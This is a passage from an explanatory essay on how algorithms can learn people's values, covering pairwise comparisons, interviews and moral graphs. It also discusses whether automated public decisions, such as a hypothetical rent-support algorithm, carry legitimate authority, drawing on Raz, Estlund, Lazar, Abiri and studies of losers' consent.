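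The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's answers to pairwise comparisons. According to *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), the project produced models of 18 people. Each model used eight facts, including the travel time, the poverty rate, and the number of weeks since the recipient's last donation. When food arrives, each participant's model ranks the recipients. The algorithm then combines the rankings with the Borda rule, a positional voting method that gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it (*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, 2026).

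With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one, and a last place none. Suppose a volunteer's model ranks a nearby church first, a shelter second and a distant school last. A pantry manager's model has the reverse order, and a dispatcher's ranks the shelter first, the school second and the church last. The church gets two points, the school three and the shelter four, so the shelter gets the food, although two of the three models ranked another recipient first.

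Using only the order of the options, rather than adding up their Bradley–Terry scores, avoids giving extra influence to people who never hesitate. The scores reflect how consistently a person chooses, not how much they care. Someone with a mild but unwavering preference for short trips gets a wider gap between scores than someone who agonises over every pair.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which shares some researchers with the food project, reports that many participants answered up to 100 comparisons and that the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy. But Maya and Tom show that a model can predict a choice without capturing the reason for it. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also object that WeBuildAI and similar projects assume people add up weighted factors, without testing whether they do.

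The evidence on trust is thinner. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI and another project as finding that people are more inclined to trust an AI tool when they understand how and why it uses certain data. It also cites them as suggesting that participation can bring an algorithm's results closer to local values, but it gives no figures for either claim. Even a large rise in trust among 18 people who helped build the algorithm wouldn't show that other volunteers and pantries trust it. Finding out whether the votes changed where food went requires a separate comparison of deliveries under the old and new methods.

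### What people click on and what they write

WeBuildAI's participants thought carefully about their comparisons, but many algorithms learn from choices that people make almost without thinking. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, measured both kinds of choice among young American social media users. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react to them as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, based on how much of that kind of content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but they showed no such preference in their reactions.

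In interviews, 20 of these users put together a feed for a fictional person and explained their decisions aloud. Their feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed less than random feeds did. The users mostly put trustworthy posts at the top, but some also considered what the person's friends had liked.

It's unclear whether clicks or coins better show what people really want. A one-minute timer encourages careless clicks, while handing out coins in front of researchers encourages people to look responsible. The coins may reflect the preferences people wish they had, like Sen's smoker who wishes for a non-smoker's preferences, more than they predict what people will read. Kim and colleagues excluded four people whose clicks and coins matched, so their interviews can't show how often the two differ.

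Developers also use comparisons to train chatbots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people pick the better of two answers, a model learns to predict their picks, and the chatbot learns to give answers that this model scores highly. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied what people ask for in their own words. They analysed instructions of two to five sentences that 1,500 people in 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI.

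Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and no other value exceeded 23 percent. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sourced claims or expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and others wanted the truth even when it was unpopular. Two people who ask for the truth may therefore want opposite answers about a fringe theory. About 15 percent mentioned whether an AI should seem human, with 57 percent of them in favour and 33 percent against.

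Many requests also had conditions. One person wanted no aggressive language "unless expressly requested", and others wanted different behaviour in professional settings and in storytelling. Pairwise comparisons could capture such conditions if a developer compared answers to the same question with and without an explicit request, so Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale slightly overstate the problem when they argue that the method can't. But the developer would have to think of the condition first, just as the hospital had to think of separating age from waiting.

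The written answers averaged only 40 words, so they show what first came to mind. For example, 2 percent of people asked for privacy, but the others may also want it. Written answers also remove only some of the guesswork involved in interpreting choices, because someone still has to interpret what people wrote. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers into categories reached an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

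### Thresholds that a weighted sum misses

In an interview, researchers can ask people what they mean by their answers. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Participants imagined being on a hospital committee writing the rules. They said which facts about a patient should count, then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained their thinking. The profiles listed the years of life a patient would gain, dependants, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and serious crimes.

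Most participants thought waiting time should count, but they disagreed about why. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and others thought whoever had waited longest should go first. If doctors found a way to make dialysis painless, waiting time would matter less to participants concerned about suffering, but just as much to those who believed in taking turns. Researchers could not predict this difference from a weight calculated from earlier choices.

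Half the participants used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a weighted sum. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and some considered waiting time only once it had reached that range. One participant treated having dependants as a yes-or-no question, because a parent's death seemed an enormous loss whether it affected one child or two. Others thought children should count only if they were young.

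A weighted sum gives every extra year of waiting the same value. Suppose a woman ignores any wait under five years. If two otherwise identical patients have waited one year and four years, she is equally likely to choose either. But if they have waited four years and seven, she chooses the one who has waited seven 95 percent of the time. The difference is three years in both pairs, so a weighted sum has to predict the same probability for both. With equally many answers to each pair, the best fit is 72.5 percent, halfway between 50 and 95, which is off by 22.5 percentage points for each pair.

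Once researchers know about this threshold, they can add "has waited at least five years" to the formula. The interviews are useful partly because they reveal what to add. A more flexible model, such as a neural network, might find the threshold if it had enough answers, but the rule it learned would be harder to see. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining weights with rules, but they didn't test this, and three choices per person would have been too few to test it.

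The interviews also showed that some people were still making up their minds. Four participants changed their view of whether a particular fact should count. One had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. Many said that assigning weights matched their own thinking best, but they could say only which facts mattered more, not by how much. A survey that required exact weights would have recorded more precise judgements than these people had made.

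To find out whether people care how an accurate model reaches its predictions, Keswani and colleagues (2026) also asked 150 Americans to choose between three equally accurate kinds of AI. In 5 of 16 areas, including medical allocation and bail but not weather prediction, most preferred an AI that reasons like a person. The descriptions may have influenced the answers, since one AI was said to reason like "a thoughtful, informed person" and another in ways that could feel foreign. Respondents were also choosing as users of an AI, so the result applies to patients and defendants only by analogy.

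### From a slogan to a moral graph

Anyone who wants to act on 500 interviews needs a way to combine the reasons people gave. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed *moral graph elicitation*, which collects people's reasons and then asks them how the reasons fit together. They tried it with 500 Americans who were representative of the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what she should do.

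The procedure starts with an interview by a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The chatbot asks what an AI should consider when responding to the girl. Some people start with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". The chatbot then asks what good thing the slogan protects, when the person has lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. It keeps returning to what the person pays attention to when making such a choice.

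The chatbot turns the answers into a *value card*, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The card leaves out anything that is only a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, but they value a place where the two can talk intimately. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied, and 97 percent ended up with one. A single word can lead to several cards. Klingefjord and colleagues show three for honesty: one about matching claims to the evidence, one about how a listener might misunderstand, and one about being true to oneself.

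Next, GPT-4 writes stories in which a character moves from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the character became wiser. The researchers consider value B wiser than value A in a context if someone who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A there. This may be because B clarifies what was important about A, or because it balances A with something else that matters.

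If most participants agree that B is wiser than A, the researchers draw an arrow from A to B and label it with the context. These arrows and cards make up the *moral graph*. PageRank, a method known for ranking web pages, then finds the leading values for each context. An arrow counts for more when it comes from a value that other arrows point to. If people judge B wiser than A, and D wiser than B, D also benefits from the votes for B. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

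The Boston father with the "Families over algorithms" sign could have started by giving a chatbot his slogan. If it had then asked how he last rearranged his family's mornings, he might have said that he made sure his children could leave the house together and without rushing. Another parent's card might be about protecting children's sleep. Both parents might then agree that it is wiser to find out which part of the morning each family depends on and protect that, because this covers both concerns.

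In the study, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented. Each participant also saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and 89 percent thought theirs was placed fairly. Three-quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues also tested a method in which people vote on one another's short statements, and it scored lower than the researchers' own method on every relevant question.

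These results are striking for a topic like abortion, but nobody had lost anything yet. The researchers had not yet trained a chatbot on the graph, so participants were judging a diagram rather than advice anyone would receive. A chatbot can also follow different values with different users, whereas a city can have only one school timetable. Even if every parent endorsed the same value card, somebody's child might still have to start at 7:15. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot resolve disputes about who wins and who loses, and they suggest voting as one alternative.

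### Noticing when elicitation has failed

People may give a reason that had nothing to do with their choice. Kim and colleagues asked participants why they had engaged with content they said they didn't want, and many blamed algorithms that reward engagement. Those algorithms don't explain why participants reacted to unreliable posts in the mock feed, which the researchers had filled with four good sources and four poor ones, though they may well explain what participants see on their phones. Keswani and colleagues also concede that their interviews can't reveal considerations that influenced people but went unmentioned.

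The best sign that a reason was invented is that it doesn't predict the person's next choice. If Tom says he cares about waiting time and then picks the younger patient in the second pair as well, his explanation was wrong or incomplete. The interviewer shouldn't assume he was being dishonest, because he may have changed his mind while talking. Repeating the question a week later can help. Someone who has learned something will probably give the new answer again, while someone who was guessing may switch back.

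An AI interviewer can also attribute views to people that they don't hold. GPT-4 writes the value cards, and people may approve a card because it makes them sound better than their own words would. When the study's participants judged which values would be wise to apply to their chosen question, they picked cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3 and 38.2 percent of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply broadly, but the result would be the same if GPT-4 had turned different concerns into similar, agreeable prose.

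To check for this, researchers could show each person a stranger's card along with their own and see whether they can tell which is theirs. They could also look for phrases that appear on many cards but that none of the participants used. The stories need a check too, because GPT-4 writes them to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't yet know how far a convincing story can sway people. An equally persuasive story about the opposite change would help to settle it. If most people approve of both, they are judging the storytelling. (An experiment on losers' consent, which the next section describes, also used AI interviews.)

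The time and money needed are easier to estimate in advance. The moral graph took each of its 500 participants about 15 minutes, or 125 hours in total, and each conversation used about 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for. At the same rate, the roughly 10,000 people Boston consulted would have needed 2,500 hours. Researchers without enough time or money interview fewer people or ask each of them less. Some people also drop out. Of the 48 who started Kim and colleagues' survey, 6 declined an interview and 7 never scheduled one or didn't turn up. *The Right to AI* adds that people tire of repeated consultations that lead to nothing. A district could save money by sending everyone a short survey and interviewing only a few families from each group that answers differently, which is close to what Keswani and colleagues recommend.

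The people most affected may not be in the study at all. Keswani and colleagues deliberately interviewed members of the general public, with or without experience of kidney disease. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's respondents were all English speakers who do paid tasks online. Even in WeBuildAI, the people who eat the donated food were not among the groups that voted, although the organisations that serve them were. Researchers can't detect such a gap from the answers, so they have to list everyone affected and check which of them took part.

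The abortion question shows what people with direct experience can add. In 60 conversations, participants said that they had had an abortion or considered one. The value they expressed most often, labelled "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22 percent of these conversations, or about 13. As more participants judged the stories, it rose to the top of the PageRank results, though it fell slightly in a simple count of votes. One value from about 13 conversations is weak evidence, but it suggests that a group can recognise the worth of experience without deciding beforehand who the experts are. That can only happen if people with the experience take part. A district that recruits parents online, in English and during the day will probably miss many mothers on fixed shifts. It can give more weight to the few who answer, but this won't add reasons that nobody in the sample gave.

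## Settling who has the right to decide

A school district that had interviewed every parent would know their reasons, but it would still have to overrule some parents, and someone needs the right to do that. In the three-household city, household A could object to a timetable that gave it an extra hour if a software vendor had imposed the timetable. People easily see the point of this objection when they also dispute the objective, but less easily when almost everyone agrees on the objective and the algorithm does the job better than the people it replaces.

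### A more accurate benefits office

In an invented example, a city pays emergency rent support to families who are about to lose their homes. The elected council wrote the eligibility rules. Each year the city's caseworkers get 120 of 1,000 applications wrong, and a new algorithm would get only 40 wrong. The head of the benefits office buys the algorithm without asking the council and tells the caseworkers to follow it. The office then refuses an application from a mother called Rosa.

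The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to act. A doctor's diagnosis has theoretical authority, and a speed limit has practical authority. The algorithm's record makes it a good theoretical authority on whether Rosa is eligible, but the head of the office needs practical authority to refuse her on the basis of its answer.

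Practical authority may be only a permission to issue and enforce decisions, or it may include the power to give other people a duty to obey. The office could therefore be entitled to withhold the money while Rosa remains free to protest, write to the newspapers and campaign for a different rule.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends the service conception of authority in *The Problem of Authority*. Its central test, the *normal justification thesis*, is that someone has authority over you to the extent that following their directives makes you more likely to act on the reasons you already have than following your own judgement would. Good directives should reflect those reasons. Himma explains in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* that a directive is also supposed to replace some of those reasons, so you shouldn't add it to them and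 weigh everything again.

The benefits office shows why the replacement matters. The caseworkers already have good reason to pay every eligible family and nobody else. Suppose they and the algorithm never get the same application wrong, so that they disagree about 160 applications and the algorithm is right about 120 of them. If the caseworkers overrule it every time, they are back to 120 errors. If they flip a coin each time, they can expect 80. Unless they can tell which disagreements the algorithm gets wrong, they can get down to 40 only by setting their own view aside.

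The test therefore seems to favour a superior algorithm, and if a better one appeared next year, the test would favour that one instead. An authority can pass the test without being elected or even popular.

However, the result depends on whose reasons we consider. The numbers show that caseworkers do better by following the algorithm. But Rosa may have a letter from her landlord that never reached the office, in which case she has information about her application that the algorithm lacks, and she gains nothing by deferring to it. Raz accepts that authority can vary from person to person in this way. For example, a government's safety rules may bind most people who take a medicine but not an expert pharmacologist. The theory is also mainly about directives, and the office is withholding money from Rosa, not really directing her to do anything.

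Raz also excludes matters that people should decide for themselves even if they decide badly, such as whom to marry. A city might treat the question of what counts as need the same way. On some readings of his theory, people must also be able to find out that an authority is reliable, which would be a problem for an office that kept its error figures secret.

*Authority and Expertise* also limits when people should obey an expert. If the expert's authority exists to make up for other people's unreliability, a policy of obeying the expert must not expose them to much the same unreliability. An office that is poor at judging applications may also be poor at noticing when its algorithm has started to fail, for example because the council changed the rules and nobody updated the software.

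Many critics think the service conception leaves out a special bond between rulers and the people they rule. Raz considers whether consent or identification with one's community might create such a bond. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the soundness of the results can't fully explain democratic authority, and *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* rejects the normal justification thesis as a test of when a democracy is legitimate. A defender of the service conception could reply that public support matters because an authority nobody follows can't help anyone act on their reasons. But support would then matter only as a means, and the head of the office could do without the council as long as the caseworkers kept following the algorithm.

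### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term *expert/boss fallacy* for the inference that someone who knows best therefore has the right to rule. He agrees that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising the good ones, but he denies that this settles who should rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A patient has good reason to listen to a doctor, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

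In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund says the question isn't rhetorical, because some people can answer it. An answer needs a further premise that connects expertise to authority. His own premise is that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every *qualified* point of view. He doesn't settle the full list of disqualified views, but it includes the view that one race has a right to rule the others. A qualified view can still be wrong. Even if the pope knew God's will, atheists could reasonably reject laws that relied on it.

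In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan replies that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to a circular defense of democracy. The worry is fair, since much depends on who decides which views are qualified. Disqualifying everybody who doubts the experts would allow the experts to rule, while disqualifying nobody would rule out every government.

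The claim that the algorithm has expertise is less controversial than the same claim about the pope or an economist. The city can have experienced reviewers check 1,000 old applications against the council's rules and count the mistakes. Someone who rejects that count without giving a reason may not hold a qualified view. Estlund's objection is therefore weaker than it first looks on the narrow question of who applies the rules most accurately.

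It is much stronger when people disagree about which mistakes matter. Suppose the algorithm's 40 errors consist of 30 eligible families who get nothing and 10 ineligible families who get paid. A more generous setting would wrongly refuse only 10 families but wrongly pay 50, making 60 errors in all:

| Setting | Eligible families refused | Ineligible families paid | Errors | Harm if a wrongful refusal counts three times as much |
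| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 30 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Generous | 10 | 50 | 60 | 80 |

The strict setting is more accurate, but the generous one does less harm if wrongly refusing a family is more than twice as bad as wrongly paying one. Checking old applications won't show whether a wrong refusal is that much worse. *Political Authority and Expertise* similarly argues that political issues are often too complex for sufficiently robust expertise to be available.

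Estlund argues that a procedure has authority because it tends to get things right and everyone with a qualified view can accept it, a position he calls *epistemic proceduralism*. He doesn't think fairness alone can give democracy its authority. Flipping a coin is also fair, since nobody has more influence over it than anybody else, but few people would obey a law chosen that way. His model is a jury trial. Trials convict some innocent people, but a jailer who privately disagrees with a verdict still shouldn't open the cell, because the trial was a serious attempt to find the truth. Similarly, a citizen may have to pay a somewhat unjust tax if a legislature passed it after hearing her objections.

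If the council had debated the algorithm, chosen a setting and voted for it, the decision to refuse Rosa could be legitimate even if the algorithm was wrong about her family. This legitimacy has limits, which Estlund doesn't specify, and losing a home may exceed them. But the head of the office currently has no such procedure to point to. The caseworkers have more right to decide than the algorithm does, although they make 80 more mistakes a year.

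This conclusion leaves the caseworkers in charge until the council votes. If the vote takes three months, that means about 20 more wrong decisions. Someone who would switch the algorithm on immediately isn't necessarily committing the expert/boss fallacy. They may accept that the head of the office has no authority to do so, but think that sparing about 20 families a wrong decision justifies acting without that authority.

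### Consent from people who need the money

The office might try to get Rosa's consent, as doctors do with their patients, by adding a box to the application form that says "I agree to an automated decision". Some philosophers hold that nobody can impose duties on you without your consent, so on their view a ticked box is at least the kind of thing that could give the office the right to decide.

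But Rosa is about to lose her home, and the form is the only way to get the money. The philosopher David Hume compared people who stay in the country where they were born to a man carried onto a ship by others, who doesn't consent to the captain's authority just by staying aboard instead of jumping into a stormy sea. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Hume's argument isn't conclusive, because people often bind themselves to avoid something terrible, as when they buy health insurance. The philosopher A. John Simmons suggests a more precise standard for tacit consent. Everyone must understand that an act counts as consent, and the consequences of refusing must not be prohibitive. A compulsory box wouldn't meet this standard, but it could be met by a box that Rosa can leave blank and still have a caseworker decide, without a longer wait.

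An office that treats silence as consent must also have the authority to ask for objections. Simmons gave the example of a board whose members consent to a meeting by staying silent when the chair invites objections. Lea Brilmayer, a legal scholar, changed the example so that a window washer makes the proposal instead of the chair. The board's silence then doesn't count as consent. A software company that announced a new eligibility rule on its website and invited comments would be in much the same position as the window washer.

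### Who, how and to what ends

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) starts from power rather than commands, which fits the case of the benefits office better. On its account, one person has power over another if they can significantly affect the other's interests, options, beliefs or desires. The office has power over Rosa because it can decide whether she keeps her home, even if it never tells her to do anything.

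Lazar thinks all such power faces objections, however well people use it. It can limit individual freedom, put some people above others, and prevent a community from governing itself. These objections disappear only if people use the power for justified ends, in the right way, and with proper authority, which Lazar calls the "what", "how" and "who" standards. A very good result may outweigh the objections without removing them. Someone who would switch on the algorithm before the vote holds roughly this view.

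*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) applies the three standards to automated decisions. Its example of a "who" question is why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may set bail conditions. Even if Joe set the same conditions, they wouldn't be binding.

The head of the benefits office does best on the "what" standard and fails the "who" standard completely. The algorithm pays more of the families the council meant to help, but that depends on the setting, which nobody with authority has chosen. Lazar judges "how" by the familiar protections of the rule of law. The office should treat like cases alike, and the algorithm probably does that better than thirty caseworkers with different habits. The office should also tell Rosa why it refused her and let her challenge the decision, and so far it has done neither.

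A single algorithm also concentrates power. A prejudiced caseworker affects only the families whose applications they handle, while one change to the algorithm affects all 1,000. Lazar gives the real example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The head of the company that sold it could influence bail decisions in many American jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another, although nobody had elected or appointed him to do that. Errors can be concentrated too. If most of the algorithm's 40 mistakes affect families who have recently moved, those families may be worse off than before, even though the total number of mistakes has fallen by two-thirds.

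Lazar illustrates the "who" standard with the contact-tracing apps used during the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities might have learned more from a central database of contacts, but people would have had less privacy. Apps could work properly only through Apple and Google's Bluetooth protocol, and the companies chose a decentralised version that couldn't feed into manual tracing. Lazar sets aside whether they were right about privacy and argues that democratic health authorities should have made the decision.

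The example is difficult for his view. Most people wouldn't want a phone company to build whatever surveillance database a government requested, and declining to build something looks different from governing. But the companies had left governments with no workable alternative, so their choice settled the matter for everyone with a phone. Someone can think the companies chose well and still want a legislature to make the next such choice.

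### What makes power seem rightful

Rosa probably won't read Estlund or Lazar before deciding whether to accept her refusal. Political scientists and psychologists study perceived legitimacy, or what leads people to regard a decision as rightful. Their findings don't establish whether the office actually has the right to decide.

The political theorist David Beetham proposed three conditions for legitimate power, which Abiri summarises as rule-conformity, justifiability and consent. First, whoever holds power must have gained and used it under established rules. The head of the benefits office would need to show that the council's rules let office heads buy such software. Second, the rules must be justifiable by beliefs that rulers and ruled share, such as the belief that rent support should go to those in most need. Third, people must show their consent through what they do, for example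 by voting or taking part in a consultation; the absence of riots is not enough.

Beetham thought power is legitimate when people's beliefs can justify it, which is different from people believing it is legitimate. But his second condition relies on beliefs people already hold, so meeting it doesn't show that those beliefs are fair. If a city's residents all thought recent arrivals deserved less help, a rule that disadvantaged those arrivals could still meet the condition.

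The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people comply with authorities such as the police and the courts partly because they regard the authority and its procedures as proper, and not only because the results benefit them. They are more willing to accept even an unfavorable decision if they had a chance to speak (voice), if the decision-maker seemed to apply the rules impartially (neutrality), and if officials treated them with respect. Explanations they can understand help to signal all of this.

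An algorithm could do well on neutrality, as the warehouse experiment suggests. Voice is harder to provide, because Rosa can type her circumstances into a form but has a say only if what she writes can change the result. Respect may depend more on the office than on the software, since a caseworker can go through an automated refusal with Rosa in person or leave her to find it in an email.

Procedures can also make power seem legitimate to citizens without giving them any control over it. Abiri reports a 2021 study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which respondents saw policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate when the policies had a legal form, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Signs of fairness, such as a chance to be heard and respectful treatment, had a larger effect.

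### Putting the rules where people can find them

Since better alignment doesn't by itself make AI legitimate, Abiri proposes three principles for regulating it. He presents them as guides that each country would have to adapt, and says that law can't create trust.

*Integration* means making the rules in institutions that people already regard as representing them. In the rent-support example, the council would adopt the algorithm's objective and setting, publish its reasons for choosing them, and fix a date to review them. Residents could petition for a change, and the council would have to respond.

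*Familiarity* means that ordinary people can recognise how an authority is governing them and predict what it will do. The city would publish a short rulebook in plain language, keep its categories stable, and announce important changes before they take effect. Abiri warns that adding more documents can make things worse. People are likely to think a rulebook is just for show if it no longer matches what the office does.

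*Contestation* means a credible second look. Rosa would learn how to challenge the refusal, an impartial reviewer with access to the records would reconsider it by a published deadline, and a successful challenge would lead to payment. Repeated successes for the same reason should also lead the council to change the rule. (The next section covers experiments on explanations and appeals.)

Abiri stresses authorship because good procedures can't replace it. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about users' posts and gives reasons, much like a court. Abiri thinks a body like this can help justify how a company moderates speech, but not the company having so much power over speech. The head of the benefits office has the same problem. An excellent appeals service would improve many decisions, but it wouldn't make the purchase any more the council's decision.

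The principles have a sensible basis in earlier research, but Abiri does not test them together. He also treats resistance as a sign that authorisation, reasons or ways to challenge a decision are missing. That is sometimes true, but many parents in San Francisco were dissatisfied simply because their school didn't get the opening time they wanted, and a council vote approving the schedule would not make that time suit them any better.

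### Humans, algorithms and mixtures of the two

Experiments on government decisions suggest that people object more to algorithms that decide than to algorithms that assist. In 2020, the communication researchers Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge one of three arrangements for making European Union policy: politicians alone, an AI system alone, or both together. People saw politicians alone as the most open to participation by citizens. They rated the mixed arrangement no lower than politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results. They tended to see the AI system alone as illegitimate.

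The mixed arrangement was therefore weak only on participation. This fits Abiri's emphasis on authorship, though it may also reflect familiarity, since people know how to vote for a politician but not how to influence an AI system. The participants were also rating hypothetical arrangements for a distant institution, rather than reacting to a decision that had just taken away their rent support.

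Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin studied a wider range of public decisions, using short descriptions that varied the type of decision, the data, the errors and the oversight. Putting a human in charge of the algorithm made its decisions seem more legitimate, even when they were likely to contain significant errors. The effect was larger for serious matters such as parole, policing and healthcare. In a companion study of private firms, notices and impact statements did little to make decisions seem legitimate, and offering an appeal couldn't make up for using an arbitrary factor such as the day of the week.

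The study also found that mistakes damaged the legitimacy of human decision-makers more than that of algorithms. This seems to contradict the 2015 finding that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm they have seen make a mistake. But participants in the 2015 experiment chose a forecaster for their own benefit, while participants in this one judged whether a public decision was legitimate. Perhaps people expect an official to know better and think that a machine can't be negligent.

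The finding about human oversight should make the benefits office cautious. Caseworkers who approve whatever the algorithm recommends change only how the decision looks, and overruling it in every disagreement triples the number of errors. Caseworkers improve the decisions only when they know something the algorithm doesn't, as the managers in Peru seem to have. The public may find all three arrangements about equally reassuring.

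### Losing a vote that was always going to go against you

In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues at MIT and Oxford studied what helps people accept a collective decision they oppose. They recruited 181 Americans with work experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, aiming for a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives.

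Participants voted on proposals to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, to use race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and to strongly prioritise domestic applicants over foreign ones. After each vote, a screen told them that the result had gone against them, whichever way they had voted.

The experiment had a two-by-two design. About half the participants had previously talked for 45 minutes with an AI interviewer, which asked aloud about their lives and their views on the three topics. Separately, about half saw a display of other people's views before they learned each result:

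| | Saw the display | Did not see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviewed by the AI | 42 people | 48 people |
| Not interviewed | 44 people | 47 people |

The display showed each interviewed person as a cartoon figure with a pseudonym. A language model used the interviews to predict how strongly each person would support the proposal. The figures were arranged from left to right by predicted support, with a dashed line marking the average. The predictions were 82 percent accurate on average. Participants had to open three profiles, one each of a person with low, medium and high support, where they could read about experiences relevant to the proposal and hear clips from the interviews. On average, they opened about four profiles and listened to six minutes of audio.

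Fulay and colleagues measured the effects in standard deviations, with 90 percent confidence intervals:

| What participants reported | Effect of the display | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding how the decisions came about | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the decisions | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
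| Support for the policies | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

If trust follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.71 would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 76th percentile. The effect on compliance is smaller and less certain, with a p-value of 0.06. The usual 95 percent interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.70, which just includes zero. Policy support did not clearly change. The display seems to have made people more accepting of the decisions without persuading them to agree, which is what losers' consent requires.

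These effects apply to people the AI hadn't interviewed. The statistical model was

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \text{AI} + \beta_2 \text{Viz} + \beta_3 (\text{AI} \times \text{Viz}) + \text{controls}$$

Here *Y* is an outcome such as trust, *AI* is 1 for people who had the interview and 0 for everyone else, and *Viz* is 1 for people who saw the display. Without the interview, the display changes trust by *β*<sub>2</sub>, or 0.71. With the interview, it changes trust by *β*<sub>2</sub> + *β*<sub>3</sub>, or about 0.18, because *β*<sub>3</sub> was −0.53.

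Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview felt more invested and reacted worse when they lost. If so, a city that consults residents at length may raise their expectations and then disappoint them. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on most other outcomes. The weaker effect on trust has other possible explanations. Interviewed people could see where the model had placed them, and some would have found the prediction wrong, although they could correct it. They had also agreed to come back a week later, while the researchers recruited the others separately, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

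It's unclear which part of the display raised trust. People who didn't see it learned the result with hardly any explanation, and one of them said, "they not giving me nothing to go on". A simple chart of predicted support might have helped them almost as much as the personal stories. Participants who listened to more audio tended to feel more connected to others and to report a change of mind, but time spent on audio and profiles had little relation to most other outcomes. That is only weak evidence that a chart would have worked nearly as well, because participants chose how long to listen.

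The decisions were also simulated. Nobody's wages changed, so participants who expressed a "willingness to comply" had no real decision to comply with and gave nothing up. Paid online volunteers may accept a lost vote more easily than a family accepts losing its rent support. Every participant lost, so the experiment can't show how the display affects winners. In a follow-up interview, one person admitted that when a result went their way, they assumed "they must have listened", and that they wouldn't have felt heard if it had gone against them.

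To make the display match the result they had already decided on, the researchers showed supporters of a proposal a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents a crowd that mostly supported it. The people in the crowd and their voices were real, but the researchers had chosen them to produce the right average. Some participants suspected that the percentages weren't real. One of them was reassured by hearing their own recording among the profiles, but this proved only that the profiles were genuine, not that the vote was. A benefits office could similarly reassure Rosa with real stories from other applicants, even if no one had read her application.

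## Explaining, adjusting and hearing appeals

Suppose the council has now voted for the algorithm and its strict setting, so the benefits office has the authority to refuse Rosa's application. The office still has to decide whether to explain the refusal, leave some room to adjust it, or hear an appeal. Any of these might correct a mistake, but it might also just make her less likely to complain.

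### Explaining the rule and explaining the result

The office could explain the rule to everyone, including why the council chose the more accurate setting even though it refuses 30 eligible families a year instead of 10. It could also explain Rosa's own result by telling her that her file had no letter from her landlord, and that the office would have paid her if it had. Computer scientists call this a *counterfactual explanation* because it describes a change that would have led to a different answer.

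Rosa needs to know about the letter to work out whether she is one of the 30, and she needs the error figures to judge whether the council should have picked the generous setting.

Individual results are harder to explain when an optimiser sets them all at once. A Boston school's hours depended on other schools' hours, so a 7:15 start may have had no reason specific to that school. The most useful honest answer might have been to state what a later start would require, such as "opening at 8:30 would take four more buses".

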